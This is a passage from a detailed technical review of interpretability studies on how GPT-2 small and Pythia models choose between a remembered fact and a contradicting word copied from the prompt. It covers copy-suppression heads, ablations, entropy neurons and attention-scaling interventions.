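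The true word first shows up at the subject ("iPhone"). There, the first MLP block raises the true word's average logit from 3.3 to 13.1 in the false statement and from 9.7 to 13.5 in the sentence the model has to complete. Ortu and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier account of recall, in which early MLP blocks add associated information to the subject's vector.

Dotsinski and colleagues dispute this. In Pythia-6.9B, they did not find the fact at the subject in any layer. The true word scored notably lower there than at the other positions they plotted, and was most visible at the words expressing the relation ("was developed by") in the false statement, especially the last one. They add that the original results for Pythia don't show the fact at the subject either.

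Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the subject signal in GPT-2, but they doubt that it reflects recall. When they sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic, over half fell under vehicles or computers. Nearly all of these ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". For prompts about arts and entertainment, which mostly don't reveal the answer, neither the factual word nor the contradicting one scored strongly at the subject. They therefore call the link between the subject and the factual prediction spurious.

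Counts by Campregher and colleagues fit this explanation. The share of prompts whose subject contains the true answer is less than half as large for Pythia (28.6 per cent) as for GPT-2, so the Pythia average includes far fewer cases that could produce the signal. But the explanation leaves open why the average score starts low. If "Honda" scored high at the subject merely because the word appears there, the score should be high before any MLP block acts, as it is for "Google" at the attribute position. The average is only 3.3 at that point, and the first MLP block adds most of the rest.

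The subject can also be important even when the answer scores low there. In the prompts of Geva and colleagues, which contained no falsehood, the right answer ranked low in the subject's vector even though the model relied on that vector to produce it. The subject's vector in Pythia could likewise carry what later heads need to produce "Apple" without scoring high for "Apple". So the replication undermines the claim that the fact is readable at the subject, but doesn't show that the model recalls the fact from somewhere else. Blocking attention to the subject in the "Redefine" prompts would test more directly whether the model relies on it.

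### The last position, layer by layer

In GPT-2 small, the false word's logit at the final "by" starts to climb steeply after four attention blocks and overtakes the true word's. It peaks at about 30 in layer 10, then drops slightly in layer 11, the last layer (counting from 0). The true word's logit also rises at this position in the late layers. Ortu and colleagues conclude that information about both words has reached this position after six or seven layers.

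Raw logits from different layers are hard to compare, because a word's score can rise along with the scores of many other words. Wiegman and colleagues therefore also converted the scores at each stage into probabilities, which compare the two words with the whole vocabulary instead of only with each other. They found that the competition emerges mainly in the later layers of GPT-2.

The timing in Pythia-6.9B is similar relative to its depth. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the layers up to about layer 17 of 32 had little effect on either word's score compared with later layers. The early layers may do more than this suggests, since the logit lens is least reliable there.

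The wording of the prompt also affects the scores within the layers. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, the overall pattern stayed the same, but the false word scored lower in both models, most visibly in the earlier layers. At the output, the two words then scored almost the same on average in GPT-2, and the true word scored higher in Pythia. These prompts differ from the originals in more than their wording, as the earlier comparison of answer rates showed, but the lower scores still suggest that exact repetition contributes to the score for "Google" well before the last layers.

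### Attention blocks and MLP blocks

Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the margin of the attention blocks at the final "by" is close to zero up to layer 4. It is positive from layer 5 to layer 10, peaking at about 1.4 in layer 9, then falls to about −0.8 in layer 11, the only layer whose attention block favours the fact overall.

The MLP margin stays near zero for longer and differs clearly from it only in layers 9 and 10, where it reaches about 0.75 in favour of the false word. Dotsinski and colleagues obtained nearly the same values from their corrected data, with attention peaks of about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9 and an MLP maximum of about 0.7. The many prompts in the original set that GPT-2 could not answer truthfully therefore don't seem to have distorted this result much.

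Many researchers regard MLP blocks as a store of facts, and their account of recall concerns early and middle blocks acting at the subject. The margins here are for MLP blocks acting at the final "by", where they push towards the false word. By layers 9 and 10, attention heads have already added a good deal of "Google" to the vector there. The late MLP blocks may be strengthening what they receive, though the margins aren't enough to confirm this.

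Attention also contributes more than the MLP blocks in Pythia-6.9B, but the margins are smaller and spread over more layers. Ortu and colleagues report that, unlike in GPT-2, the MLP blocks in Pythia's last layers favour the true word. This could partly explain why Pythia gives the fact more often than GPT-2. Removing those blocks would test this explanation.

The comparison shows that attention contributes most to the difference between the two words' scores at the last position. It doesn't show which block contributes most to the score for "Apple" itself, because the margin leaves out anything that raises both scores equally.

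### A handful of heads

Within the attention blocks, a few heads account for most of the margin. L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10, with both numbers counted from 0. The table shows the heads that Ortu and colleagues single out in GPT-2 small, plus L10H0 and L10H10, which Campregher and colleagues also list among the strongest copy-favouring heads.

| Head | Favours | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| L7H2 and L7H10 | the false word | together 75% of layer 7's positive margin |
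| L9H6 and L9H9 | the false word | together 65% of layer 9's margin |
| L10H0 and L10H10 | the false word | among the four strongest copy-favouring heads |
| L10H7 | the true word | 33% of all negative margin in the model |
| L11H10 | the true word | 37% of all negative margin in the model |

The 75 and 65 per cent are each measured within a single layer, while the 33 and 37 per cent are shares of all the negative contributions in the model. Two of the 144 heads therefore supply about 70 per cent of the total contribution against "Google" relative to "Apple".

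The attention block of layer 10 favours the false word overall, even though one of its heads, L10H7, pulls strongly the other way. L10H0 and L10H10 outweigh L10H7, so looking only at whole blocks would have hidden its effect. In layer 11, no heads outweigh L11H10 in this way, and the block's total turns negative.

In replications, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed that a small number of heads in the second half of GPT-2 dominate, and Wiegman and colleagues also found that a specialised subset of heads drives the outcome. Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". None changed which word the important heads in GPT-2 favoured, though the strength of the heads varied somewhat. This makes it unlikely that the heads are responding to "Redefine" as an instruction.

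Dotsinski and colleagues found more specialised heads in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2, as one might expect in a model with seven times as many heads. The main fact-favouring heads in Pythia-6.9B are L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, and the strongest copy-favouring head is L15H17.

Yu and colleagues had found more heads that can favour the fact in their capitals test, some of them in early layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that they may have found fewer and more specialised heads because their prompts cover more topics. Other possible reasons they mention are that their prompts were worded differently and that they changed attention in a narrower way. Their short list of heads may therefore not hold for other models or other kinds of prompt.

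### The fact-favouring heads attend to the false word

Ortu and colleagues found that all the most active heads attend strongly from the final "by" to the attribute position, whether they favour the true word or the false one. L10H7 and L11H10, which favour "Apple", read from "Google", just as L9H9 does, rather than from "iPhone", where information about the phone should be.

L10H7 and L11H10 use the vector at "Google" to lower the score for "Google", whereas a copying head uses the same vector to raise it. On average, they lower the logit of the false word by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, by far the largest reductions of any heads in the model.

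These heads don't appear to raise the true word's score. The score they give it is below the average for their two layers. Reading from the attribute position makes sense because a head needs information about which word to lower. The vector at "Google" provides it, so the head can lower the score of "Google" without lowering that of "Apple" as much. The head can do this without any information about who developed the iPhone.

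L10H7 lowers the false word's score slightly more, but L11H10 accounts for a larger share of the negative margin. The true word's score, the other term of the margin, must therefore be at least 0.08 higher in the output of L11H10 than in that of L10H7. The published averages don't show whether this difference comes from some sensitivity to the fact or from how similar the two words' vectors happen to be.

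It is slightly less certain that the heads lower "Google" than that they favour "Apple" over it, because the sign of a single logit such as −1.13 depends on the baseline, unlike the margin between the two logits. Other evidence also suggests that they lower "Google". Boosting these heads makes GPT-2 more likely to produce a third word, as one would expect if they mainly lower one wrong answer. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed that the heads lower the false word in GPT-2 and found similar results in Pythia-6.9B.

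### Removing the two heads

The margins describe what the heads contribute, but only an intervention can show whether the model's answer depends on that contribution. Ortu and colleagues ablated L10H7 and L11H10 together in GPT-2 small, and the number of prompts in which the fact won fell from 413 to 65 in a set of 10,000. So in most of the rare cases where GPT-2 small gives the fact despite the false statement, its answer depends on at least one of these heads.

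Campregher and colleagues obtained almost the same result with a narrower intervention. In both heads, they zeroed only the attention from the final position to the attribute position. The number of factual answers fell from 412 to 65, so practically all of the heads' effect on these prompts appears to come from their attention to the false word.

The effect holds even when the two sentences in the prompt are worded differently. Campregher and colleagues cut the same link in all nine combinations of their three sentence patterns, and the number of factual answers fell by 77 to 93 per cent each time. For instance, the number fell from 2,186 to 506 when "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" came before the plain sentence.

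L10H7 and L11H10 are also active in the ordinary "Redefine" prompts, where copying still nearly always wins. In most prompts, the copy-favouring heads in layers 7 to 10 add more to the lead of "Google" than these two heads take away. The two heads change the outcome only in the minority of prompts where the two words' scores are already close enough for a reduction of about 2 logits to reverse their order. In those prompts, "Apple" must have received its high score from other components, and the tracing gives little evidence about which ones.

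### Contributions that pass through other components

Logit inspection measures only a head's direct effect on the final scores. Layers 0 to 4 could therefore do essential work despite their near-zero margins. For example, they could mark "Google" as the word that follows "by" so that an induction head can attend to it.

The late heads can also affect each other. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, found that L10H7, and to a lesser extent L11H10, lower the score of a word that appears in the prompt and that earlier layers already predict. If L9H9 makes "Google" likely, it may therefore also trigger part of the push against "Google" one layer later. Removing L9H9 would remove its direct support for "Google" but could also weaken that push, so the total change could be smaller than L9H9's margin suggests.

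The ablation of L10H7 and L11H10 includes such indirect effects, because the researchers let the model finish running and looked at its final answer. For the copy-favouring heads, these studies mostly measure direct contributions. Wiegman and colleagues provide some causal support. They report that boosting the fact-favouring heads increases factual answers, and that weakening copy heads as well increases them further.

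The replications also differ on what the fact-favouring heads respond to. Wiegman and colleagues describe them as regulators that suppress copying of a false word and promote copying of a true one, whereas Campregher and colleagues think they suppress copying in general. The tracing results can't distinguish between these readings, because the word the model could copy is false in every "Redefine" prompt.

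## Do the fact-favouring heads recognise falsehood, or only suppress copying?

One way to test whether L10H7 and L11H10 react to falsehood or to repetition is to study them on ordinary text, where most of the words a model might repeat are neither true nor false. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this for L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages GPT-2 learned from. Earlier studies had found heads that systematically pushed against the right answer in narrow tasks, and they wanted to explain what such heads are for, rather than starting from conflicts between facts and prompts.

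### What L10H7 does in ordinary text

Their standard example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". They describe the head's work in three steps.

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that already stands in the text. In this case they predict "love".
2. At the final "and", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" and every other word more likely.

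This is called copy suppression. It also happens in a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the earlier layers predict another "Adobe", the head lowers that prediction, and the text continues with "passwords". The head does little when the earlier layers don't predict a repetition, so the rule is narrower than "lower every word that has occurred before".

McDougall and colleagues checked how common this is by looking at the 5 per cent of completions where L10H7 improved the model's prediction most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80 per cent of the completions they sampled from this group, all three steps were visible: the repeated word was among the ten most likely words before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

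### Evidence from the weights

Cases where a head is most useful may not be typical of it. McDougall and colleagues therefore also studied the head's weights, which are the same for every prompt. For the half that determines what the head writes, they computed

$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, E$$

where $E$ contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 numbers. Each column shows how every token's score changes when the head reads one particular token. For $E$ the researchers used the vectors as they stand after the first MLP block, because GPT-2 small appears to identify words by these and not by the raw token vectors. When they deleted the raw vectors from the residual stream after that block, the model's predictions even became very slightly better.

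If L10H7 suppresses the tokens it attends to, a token's effect on its own score should be among the lowest in its column. This effect was among the ten lowest for 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5 per cent for 98.86 per cent. The pattern was almost as strong in real text. When the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 per cent of the time. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

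The head often suppresses a variant of a word even more than the word itself. After "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" most, and after "Wrap" it may suppress "wrapping" most. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a small group of related tokens at once.

The other half of the weights determines where the head reads. Here the corresponding table is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, E$$

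where $W_{QK}$ combines the weights that produce queries and keys. Using the unembedding vector of "love" as the query imitates a residual stream in which the earlier layers predict "love" and nothing else. The table then shows which token in the text would attract the head most. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

The head seems to attend to words the model is predicting. When McDougall and colleagues built the query from the token at the current position instead of from a predicted one, the match was much weaker. This makes it less likely that the head is only pairing similar vectors, which could happen because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent words and to score them.

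In the iPhone prompt, L10H7 could therefore find "Google" and lower its score simply because the earlier layers predict it and it appears in the prompt. But this analysis tests the head on single tokens outside their sentences, so it can't rule out that a false sentence changes how strongly the head acts.

### How much of the head does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions. They removed everything else the head does and measured how much of its effect survived. At each position, they kept what the head read from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly as the next token, and replaced what it read from the others with averages. Of what they kept from each token, they then used only the part that lowered that token's score.

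They then compared the model's predictions with and without these changes, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression left}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average distance from the unmodified model's predictions. If copy suppression were everything the head did, the numerator would be zero and the share 100 per cent. In the 1 per cent of completions where removing the head changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1 per cent.

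Other measures in the same paper give lower figures. KL divergence takes little notice of changes to very unlikely words, even when one of them is the correct next word. When the researchers measured the absolute change in the model's prediction error instead, copy suppression accounted for 45 per cent. (For the net change, in which improvements and losses cancel, it was 82 per cent.)

A stricter test of the attention step also gave weaker results. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each token using only how strongly the residual stream pointed towards predicting that token. This recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect. The share rose to 61 per cent after they included related words and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. Something else in the residual stream also affects the head's attention, and the researchers say they don't know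 what it represents.

The 76.9 per cent also needs to be compared with the scores of other heads. L10H7 scored highest of the heads in layers 9 to 11, but parts of the same procedure recovered more than half of the effect of many heads that aren't suppressors. It is well established that L10H7 mainly performs copy suppression, but the results in the paper's own appendices make its claim of "at least" 76.9 per cent harder to defend.

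Less is known about L11H10, even though it contributes more of the negative margin in the "Redefine" prompts than L10H7 does.

### What happens when a copying head is gone

If L10H7 responds to a predicted copy, removing the heads that make the prediction should weaken its suppression. McDougall and colleagues tested this with an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary visit a store and Mary then hands someone a bottle of milk. The sentence breaks off just before the recipient's name, so the model should complete it with "John". A few attention heads, known as name mover heads, copy "John" to the end of the sentence. L10H7 and L11H10 then lower the score for "John", but not by enough to change the answer.

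When the researchers removed the name mover heads, later heads partly made up for the loss. This is called self-repair, a term for changes in some components that compensate for damage to others. To divide it among the later components, let $x_c$ be what component $c$ adds to the lead of "John" over "Mary" in the intact model, and $y_c$ what it adds after the removal. The component's share of the repair is

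$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 per cent. The earlier heads no longer predicted "John" as strongly, so these two suppressors reduced its score less. They did not support "John" in any new way.

Most of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which attend more to "John" and copy it themselves once the name movers are gone.

A further experiment replaced only what the two suppressors received from the name movers, using values from prompts that gave no reason to single out "John". The suppressors had been attending to "John" more than to "Mary". This preference almost disappeared after the replacement, with the difference in attention falling to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

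L9H6 and L9H9 are the name movers that most influence where L10H7 attends. They also supply most of layer 9's support for "Google" in the "Redefine" prompts, so the suppression of "Google" probably depends on them as well.

The two suppressors can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 doesn't lower a predicted word, L11H10 can still act on the prediction one layer later. McDougall and colleagues estimate that L11H10 carries up to half of the effect L10H7 has on the model's prediction error through other components. Ortu and colleagues removed both heads at once when they tested how often the fact still won, so neither head could compensate for the other.

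### Two hypotheses

Campregher and colleagues turned the question into two hypotheses that make different predictions. The first, which may be called the falsehood hypothesis, is that the fact-favouring heads suppress words that the model treats as untrue answers. They based this hypothesis on Ortu and colleagues' account, in which these heads help the fact by suppressing the false word. The second, the copying hypothesis, is that the heads suppress copying from the prompt, whatever the copied word is.

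Whether the heads recognise falsehood or only suppress copying, they should lower the model's score for "Google" after "iPhone was developed by Google". The two explanations differ when the prompt is "iPhone was developed by Apple", which is true. Only heads that suppress copying should then lower the score for "Apple".

Some evidence from McDougall and colleagues suggests that these heads suppress copying even when the copied text isn't false. In the sentence about John and Mary, "John" is the correct answer, yet both heads suppress it. L10H7 also suppresses the correct continuation of a repeated random sequence, which is a copy of earlier tokens and makes no statement that could be false. This behaviour is called anti-induction because it reverses what induction heads do. The researchers scored many heads on anti-induction and on suppressing the name in the John-and-Mary task, and L10H7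 ranked highest on both.

In ordinary text, L10H7 also worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it. A head that could recognise wrong words should improve it more often. This is only weak evidence that L10H7 can't recognise them, since most heads in the last three layers worsen the prediction in more than a quarter of cases.

None of these tests involves a learned fact, so they don't rule out a modified falsehood hypothesis, in which the heads suppress copying in general but do so more strongly when the copied word contradicts a fact the model has learned. L10H7 could in principle have access to such a contradiction, because it acts in one of the last layers, when the vector at the final "by" already carries support for both "Apple" and "Google".

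### When the statement in the prompt is true

Campregher and colleagues tested the hypotheses by replacing the false word in every prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Copying and recall then lead to the same answer, so the task should be easy for the model. They then increased the fact-favouring heads' attention to the true word in the statement.

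Boosting L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small made the model steadily less accurate, with no harmless range. It answered correctly on less than 90 per cent of prompts at a factor of 5 and less than 70 per cent at a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70 per cent at a factor of 10. Its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also", as one would expect if the heads suppress the obvious answer without promoting another.

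Campregher and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress copying in general. The evidence about what the heads write is strong, because they make a word they attend to less likely whether it is true or false. If they acted only on falsehoods, amplifying them would have had no effect on true words.

But the test doesn't show that the heads lower true and false words equally strongly when their attention is left unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head lowers "Google" by 1 after a false statement but lowers "Apple" by only 0.25 after a true one. The head would be distinguishing quite sharply between the two. If researchers multiply its attention by 10, it lowers "Apple" by 2.5. The extra 2.25 is enough to reduce a probability of 95 per cent to about 67 per cent. In prompts where "Apple" had a smaller lead, another word would take first place, so accuracy would fall even though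 the head was sensitive to the truth.

A more direct test would compare the heads' normal contributions on matched prompts, one with "Apple" in the statement and one with "Google". If L10H7 suppresses copying as McDougall and colleagues describe, it should lower the logit of "Apple" after the true statement at least as much as it lowers that of "Google" after the false one. This is because copying and recall would both support "Apple" by layer 10, so the earlier layers should predict it more strongly than "Google". The modified falsehood hypothesis predicts that L10H7 lowers the logit of "Apple" less.

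Campregher and colleagues also don't report boosting randomly chosen heads on the true prompts as a control, so some of the loss of accuracy could come from interfering with any late attention heads. They did run this control on the false prompts, using heads in the same layers of GPT-2, and the model mostly kept giving the false answer at factors up to 10. This makes general interference unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-2.

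### When the subject gives the answer away

If the heads only suppress the copied word, the answer that replaces it must come from somewhere else. Campregher and colleagues therefore split the GPT-2 prompts by whether the subject contains the true answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. They boosted L10H7 and L11H10 tenfold in both groups.

| GPT-2 small, factor 10 | True word | False word | Some other word |
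|---|---|---|---|
| Subject contains the answer (6,229 prompts) | 71% | 29% for these two together | |
| Subject doesn't contain it (3,771 prompts) | 23% | 32% | 45% |

When the subject doesn't contain the answer, the model most often outputs a word that is neither the true answer nor the false one. The boosted heads weaken "Google", and the model then outputs whichever word has the most support left. If "Honda" appears a few words earlier in the prompt, the model often outputs that. If the model has to rely on recall alone, it usually doesn't produce the fact.

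This counts against the idea that the two heads retrieve facts, which Ortu and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues also doubted. It is less useful for choosing between the two hypotheses, because a head that recognised that "Google" was false but couldn't supply "Apple" would produce the same results.

The copying hypothesis can explain the first row of the table, even though "Honda" is also in the prompt and a head that opposes all copying might be expected to lower it too. When the researchers boosted the heads, they multiplied only the attention to the false word in the statement and left the attention to the subject at its normal strength. The extra suppression therefore fell only on the false word.

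In Pythia-6.9B, boosting also raised the share of true answers more when the subject contained the answer, but the gap between the two groups of prompts was much smaller. In the 7,145 prompts where the subject didn't contain the answer, the share rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent. Pythia-6.9B probably recalls more facts that can replace the suppressed word.

### Do the heads reward true copies?

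Wiegman and colleagues conclude instead that the same heads in GPT-2, which they call copy regulators, do distinguish between true and false, rewarding true copies and penalising false ones. The abstract of their paper gives no numbers and does not describe the prompts, so it can't be used to compare the size of the reward with the loss of accuracy that Campregher and colleagues measured.

The two results may still be compatible if the heads' effect depends on where the copied true word appears. In most of the GPT-2 prompts, the model can copy the true word from the subject. When the heads lower the probability of "Microsoft" in the false statement about a Honda, the probability of "Honda" rises, which could look as if the heads favour copying the truth. Campregher and colleagues put the true word in the statement itself, at the position where the heads normally attend, and the heads suppressed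 it.

The strength of the intervention is another possible reason, since factors of 5 and 10 take the heads far outside their normal range. Their normal contribution to a true word might be small and positive in some prompts, for example because the vector at that position also carries information about the subject. But multiplying the attention to a position can't make a positive contribution from that position negative. If the heads' direct effect on "Apple" were positive, boosting would have to suppress the word indirectly, through the later MLP block or other heads.

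The choice of measure could also matter, because a component can lower a word's logit and still raise its probability if it lowers the logits of competing words more. Wiegman and colleagues used both logits and probabilities, and an effect that is positive in one may be negative in the other. Some of their experiments also changed several heads at once, which makes it hard to attribute the final answer to L10H7 alone.

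The published evidence better supports the copy-suppression hypothesis. The weights of L10H7 lower the logit of nearly every token the head reads, and the head suppresses correct names and random tokens as well as false companies. The regulator account requires the surrounding sentence to reverse this effect when the word is true. That could happen, since something unexplained does influence the head's attention, but it would need to be shown on prompts where the true word appears only in the statement, without boosting the heads.

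### Why would training produce such heads?

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why a model would learn to copy in layer 9 and then suppress that copying in layer 10. They regard all three as speculative, and none requires the model to distinguish true statements from false ones.

The first concerns confidence. During training, a model gains little by raising a correct prediction from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but it incurs a large penalty if such a confident prediction is wrong. Heads that suppress the most likely word would limit these losses. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, whereas L10H7 makes it less so. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed whether the model was too confident overall. The published direction of this change is the opposite of what one would expect from a head that reduces overconfidence, so this result is best treated with caution.

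Alternatively, the heads may correct a tendency in earlier layers to repeat words too often. Most content words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so simply repeating them works fairly well as a way to predict the next word. Function words such as "of" don't become more likely after they appear, which fits the finding that L10H7 suppresses them least.

The third explanation is that the heads may have formed to remove a bias in models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This shared matrix gives each word a high initial score for following itself. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so the bias can't be the only reason such heads exist.

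### Neurons that hold copying back

Attention heads may not be the only components that restrain copying. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied entropy neurons, a small group of units in the MLP blocks. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. An entropy neuron's vector points in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, so it barely changes which word ranks first. It can still affect the probabilities, because the model rescales the whole residual stream before computing its logits. A large vector that scores no words makes everything else smaller after rescaling, and the probabilities become more even. (Entropy is a measure of how evenly they are spread.)

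Tighidet and colleagues followed up on an earlier finding that induction heads influence these neurons. They tested five models with up to 8 billion weights on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and classed each answer as copied, remembered or neither. They then fixed the last layer's entropy neurons at their average activity, so that they no longer responded to the individual prompt. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, this involved 12 of 8,192 neurons. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons.

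The effect is small. Answers moved from one category to another in 0.1 per cent of prompts for Pythia-1.4B and 1.0 per cent for Phi-1.5, with the other three models in between. For Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, the effect was about as large as the largest effects among the random sets. For Mistral-7B, about one in eleven random sets had a larger effect.

The table shows how many answers turned into copies. The figures in brackets are averages for the random sets.

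| Model | Of answers that were neither, now copied | Of remembered answers, now copied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, and in four of the five models removing them does turn more of the "neither" answers into copies. Their introductory diagram shows the neurons suppressing the copied "Italy" in favour of the remembered "France". The data support this more specific effect only for Mistral-7B and, weakly, for Phi-1.5. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, removing random neurons turned more remembered answers into copies than removing entropy neurons did.

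The results also depend heavily on the value at which the researchers fix the neurons. Fixing them at an unusually high value changed the category of 99.5 per cent of Llama-3-8B's answers, compared with 0.5 per cent when they were fixed at their average value. The high setting shows that the neurons can disrupt the model, but it is poor evidence of what they normally do.

Every prompt in this study contradicts what the model remembers, so the study can't show whether the neurons respond to falsehood. They probably don't, because they make all the probabilities more even and can't single out "Italy". L10H7 is much more selective, since it lowers the probability of one particular word, but it targets that word because the model is about to repeat it.

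## Can the answer be switched by changing activity inside the model?

Removing L10H7 and L11H10 makes GPT-2 small give fewer remembered facts. If these heads determine some answers by suppressing "Google", strengthening them should produce more remembered facts, and reversing similar heads in other models should produce more copying. Researchers have tried both, changing only the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt and leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. They switched answers in both directions, though turning a remembered answer into a copied one has usually taken a smaller change than the reverse.

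### Three kinds of intervention

A head's output is a sum, with one term for each position it reads from. Scaling the head multiplies every term by the same factor $\alpha$, and a negative factor reverses them. In the iPhone prompt, this scales the contribution from "Google" along with those from "iPhone" and every other word.

Scaling one attention weight changes a single term. Let $g$ be the position of "Google". Multiplying the weight on that position by $\alpha$ has the same effect as adding

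$$(\alpha - 1)\, A_{ig}\, W_O W_V\, x_g$$

to the head's output.

Steering changes the residual stream directly. Researchers take a fixed vector $v$ and add it at chosen positions after a chosen layer:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

Researchers can also steer the model by setting the residual stream's value along one direction and leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. Every later component then receives the changed stream, so steering can work even if researchers don't know which attention heads matter. But they also learn less about which heads those are when it succeeds.

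### Scaling a whole head

Yu and colleagues chose their heads using 200 prompts from the capitals test. Pythia-1.4b had answered half of them with the true capital and half with the false one. They measured how strongly each head favoured one city over the other, then rescaled the most promising heads and kept those that changed the most answers. They selected L15H7, which favours the true capital, and a head in layer 19 that favours the false one.

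They then applied the changes to all 62,992 prompts. Multiplying the output of L15H7, just one of the model's 384 heads, by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals from 26 to 86.2 per cent and cut the share of true ones from 43 to 4 per cent. Figure titles in the appendix give the factor as −1.5, so its exact value is uncertain.

Some of the new copies replaced answers that had named neither city. The share of such answers fell from about 31 per cent before the change to about 10 per cent after it. That drop matches roughly 21 points of the 60-point rise in copying, and the loss of true answers matches the other 39.

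The wording of the answers also changed. Before the intervention, Pythia-1.4b began 7,961 answers with "The capital of [country] is", and many of its failures were replies like "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Afterwards it began 57,440 answers with "The capital of [country] is", more than 90 per cent of the total, and 92 per cent of those named the false city.

So reversing L15H7 may work largely by making the model start to repeat the false sentence. Once it has written "The capital of Poland is", continuing the repetition naturally leads to the false city. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reversal makes the model attend more to the prompt and carry out the copying task, but say that this needs more experiments. One option would be to supply the opening words of the answer and let the model complete them with and without the reversal. That would separate the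 head's effect on which city the model names from its effect on the form of the reply.

L15H7 is called a memory head, but it was selected by the difference between two logits, which does not distinguish a head that raises "Warsaw" from one that lowers "London". The published results therefore fit two explanations of why a negative factor made the model repeat more of the prompt. If L15H7 normally suppresses copying, the negative factor would turn it into a copying head. If it normally supplies the true capital, the negative factor would make it lower the logit for "Warsaw", so the model would copy "London" more often.

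With a different sample of prompts, Yu and colleagues found that another head, L11H11, gave similar results to L15H7 at the same factor of −0.7. They left it out of the main analysis because its weights were harder to interpret. In the larger models they tested, single heads needed much stronger scaling. The appendix gives factors of −2.8 for a head in Pythia-2.8b and −6.8 for one in GPT-2 XL.

Increasing the share of true capitals was harder. Boosting L15H7 in Pythia-1.4b raised it only from 43 to 50 per cent. Campregher and colleagues write that the share never exceeded 20 per cent in this experiment. That can't be right for the full set, because the unmodified model already reached 43 per cent. Weakening the layer-19 head, which should also favour the remembered fact, was not much more effective.

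Boosting the layer-19 head increased copying by only about 12 points, while true answers fell by about 20. The model still named the true capital more often for countries common in its training text, and the boost barely increased copying when the false city was a common one. Reversing L15H7 almost completely removed these frequency effects, so rare and common countries gave nearly the same results.

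### Scaling a single attention weight

Ortu and colleagues intervened much more narrowly. In GPT-2 small, they scaled the attention from the final "by" to the false word in two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which changed two of the 33,264 attention weights in a typical prompt. Of the factors they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best. With it, the model chose the fact over the false word in about 50 per cent of prompts, up from 4 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, they applied the same factor to three heads, L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, and that share rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

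A rough calculation shows how strong this intervention is. In the unmodified GPT-2, the two heads lower the logit of the false word by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. If all of this came from their attention to the false word, a factor of 5 would make it five times as large, and the additional reduction would be

$$(5 - 1) \times (1.13 + 1.05) \approx 8.7$$

Lowering a word's logit by 8.7 makes that word about 6,000 times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. The false word still wins about half the time, so the real reduction is probably smaller in many prompts.

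One reason is that the calculation ignores normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream before computing its logits, so a large added vector makes everything else in the stream count for less. The heads also interact. L11H10 suppresses words that earlier layers predict, so once the boosted L10H7 has made "Google" less likely, L11H10 should attend to it less, and the factor of 5 then multiplies a smaller weight. Finally, 1.13 and 1.05 are averages, so on some prompts the heads will have had little suppression to amplify.

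### Checks on the boosted heads

Multiplying attention weights by 5 or 10 might stop a model from copying simply by disrupting it, whichever heads are chosen. Campregher and colleagues tested this with four random selections of heads in GPT-2. The model mostly kept copying at factors up to 10, but above that it sometimes produced words that were neither the true answer nor the false one from the prompt.

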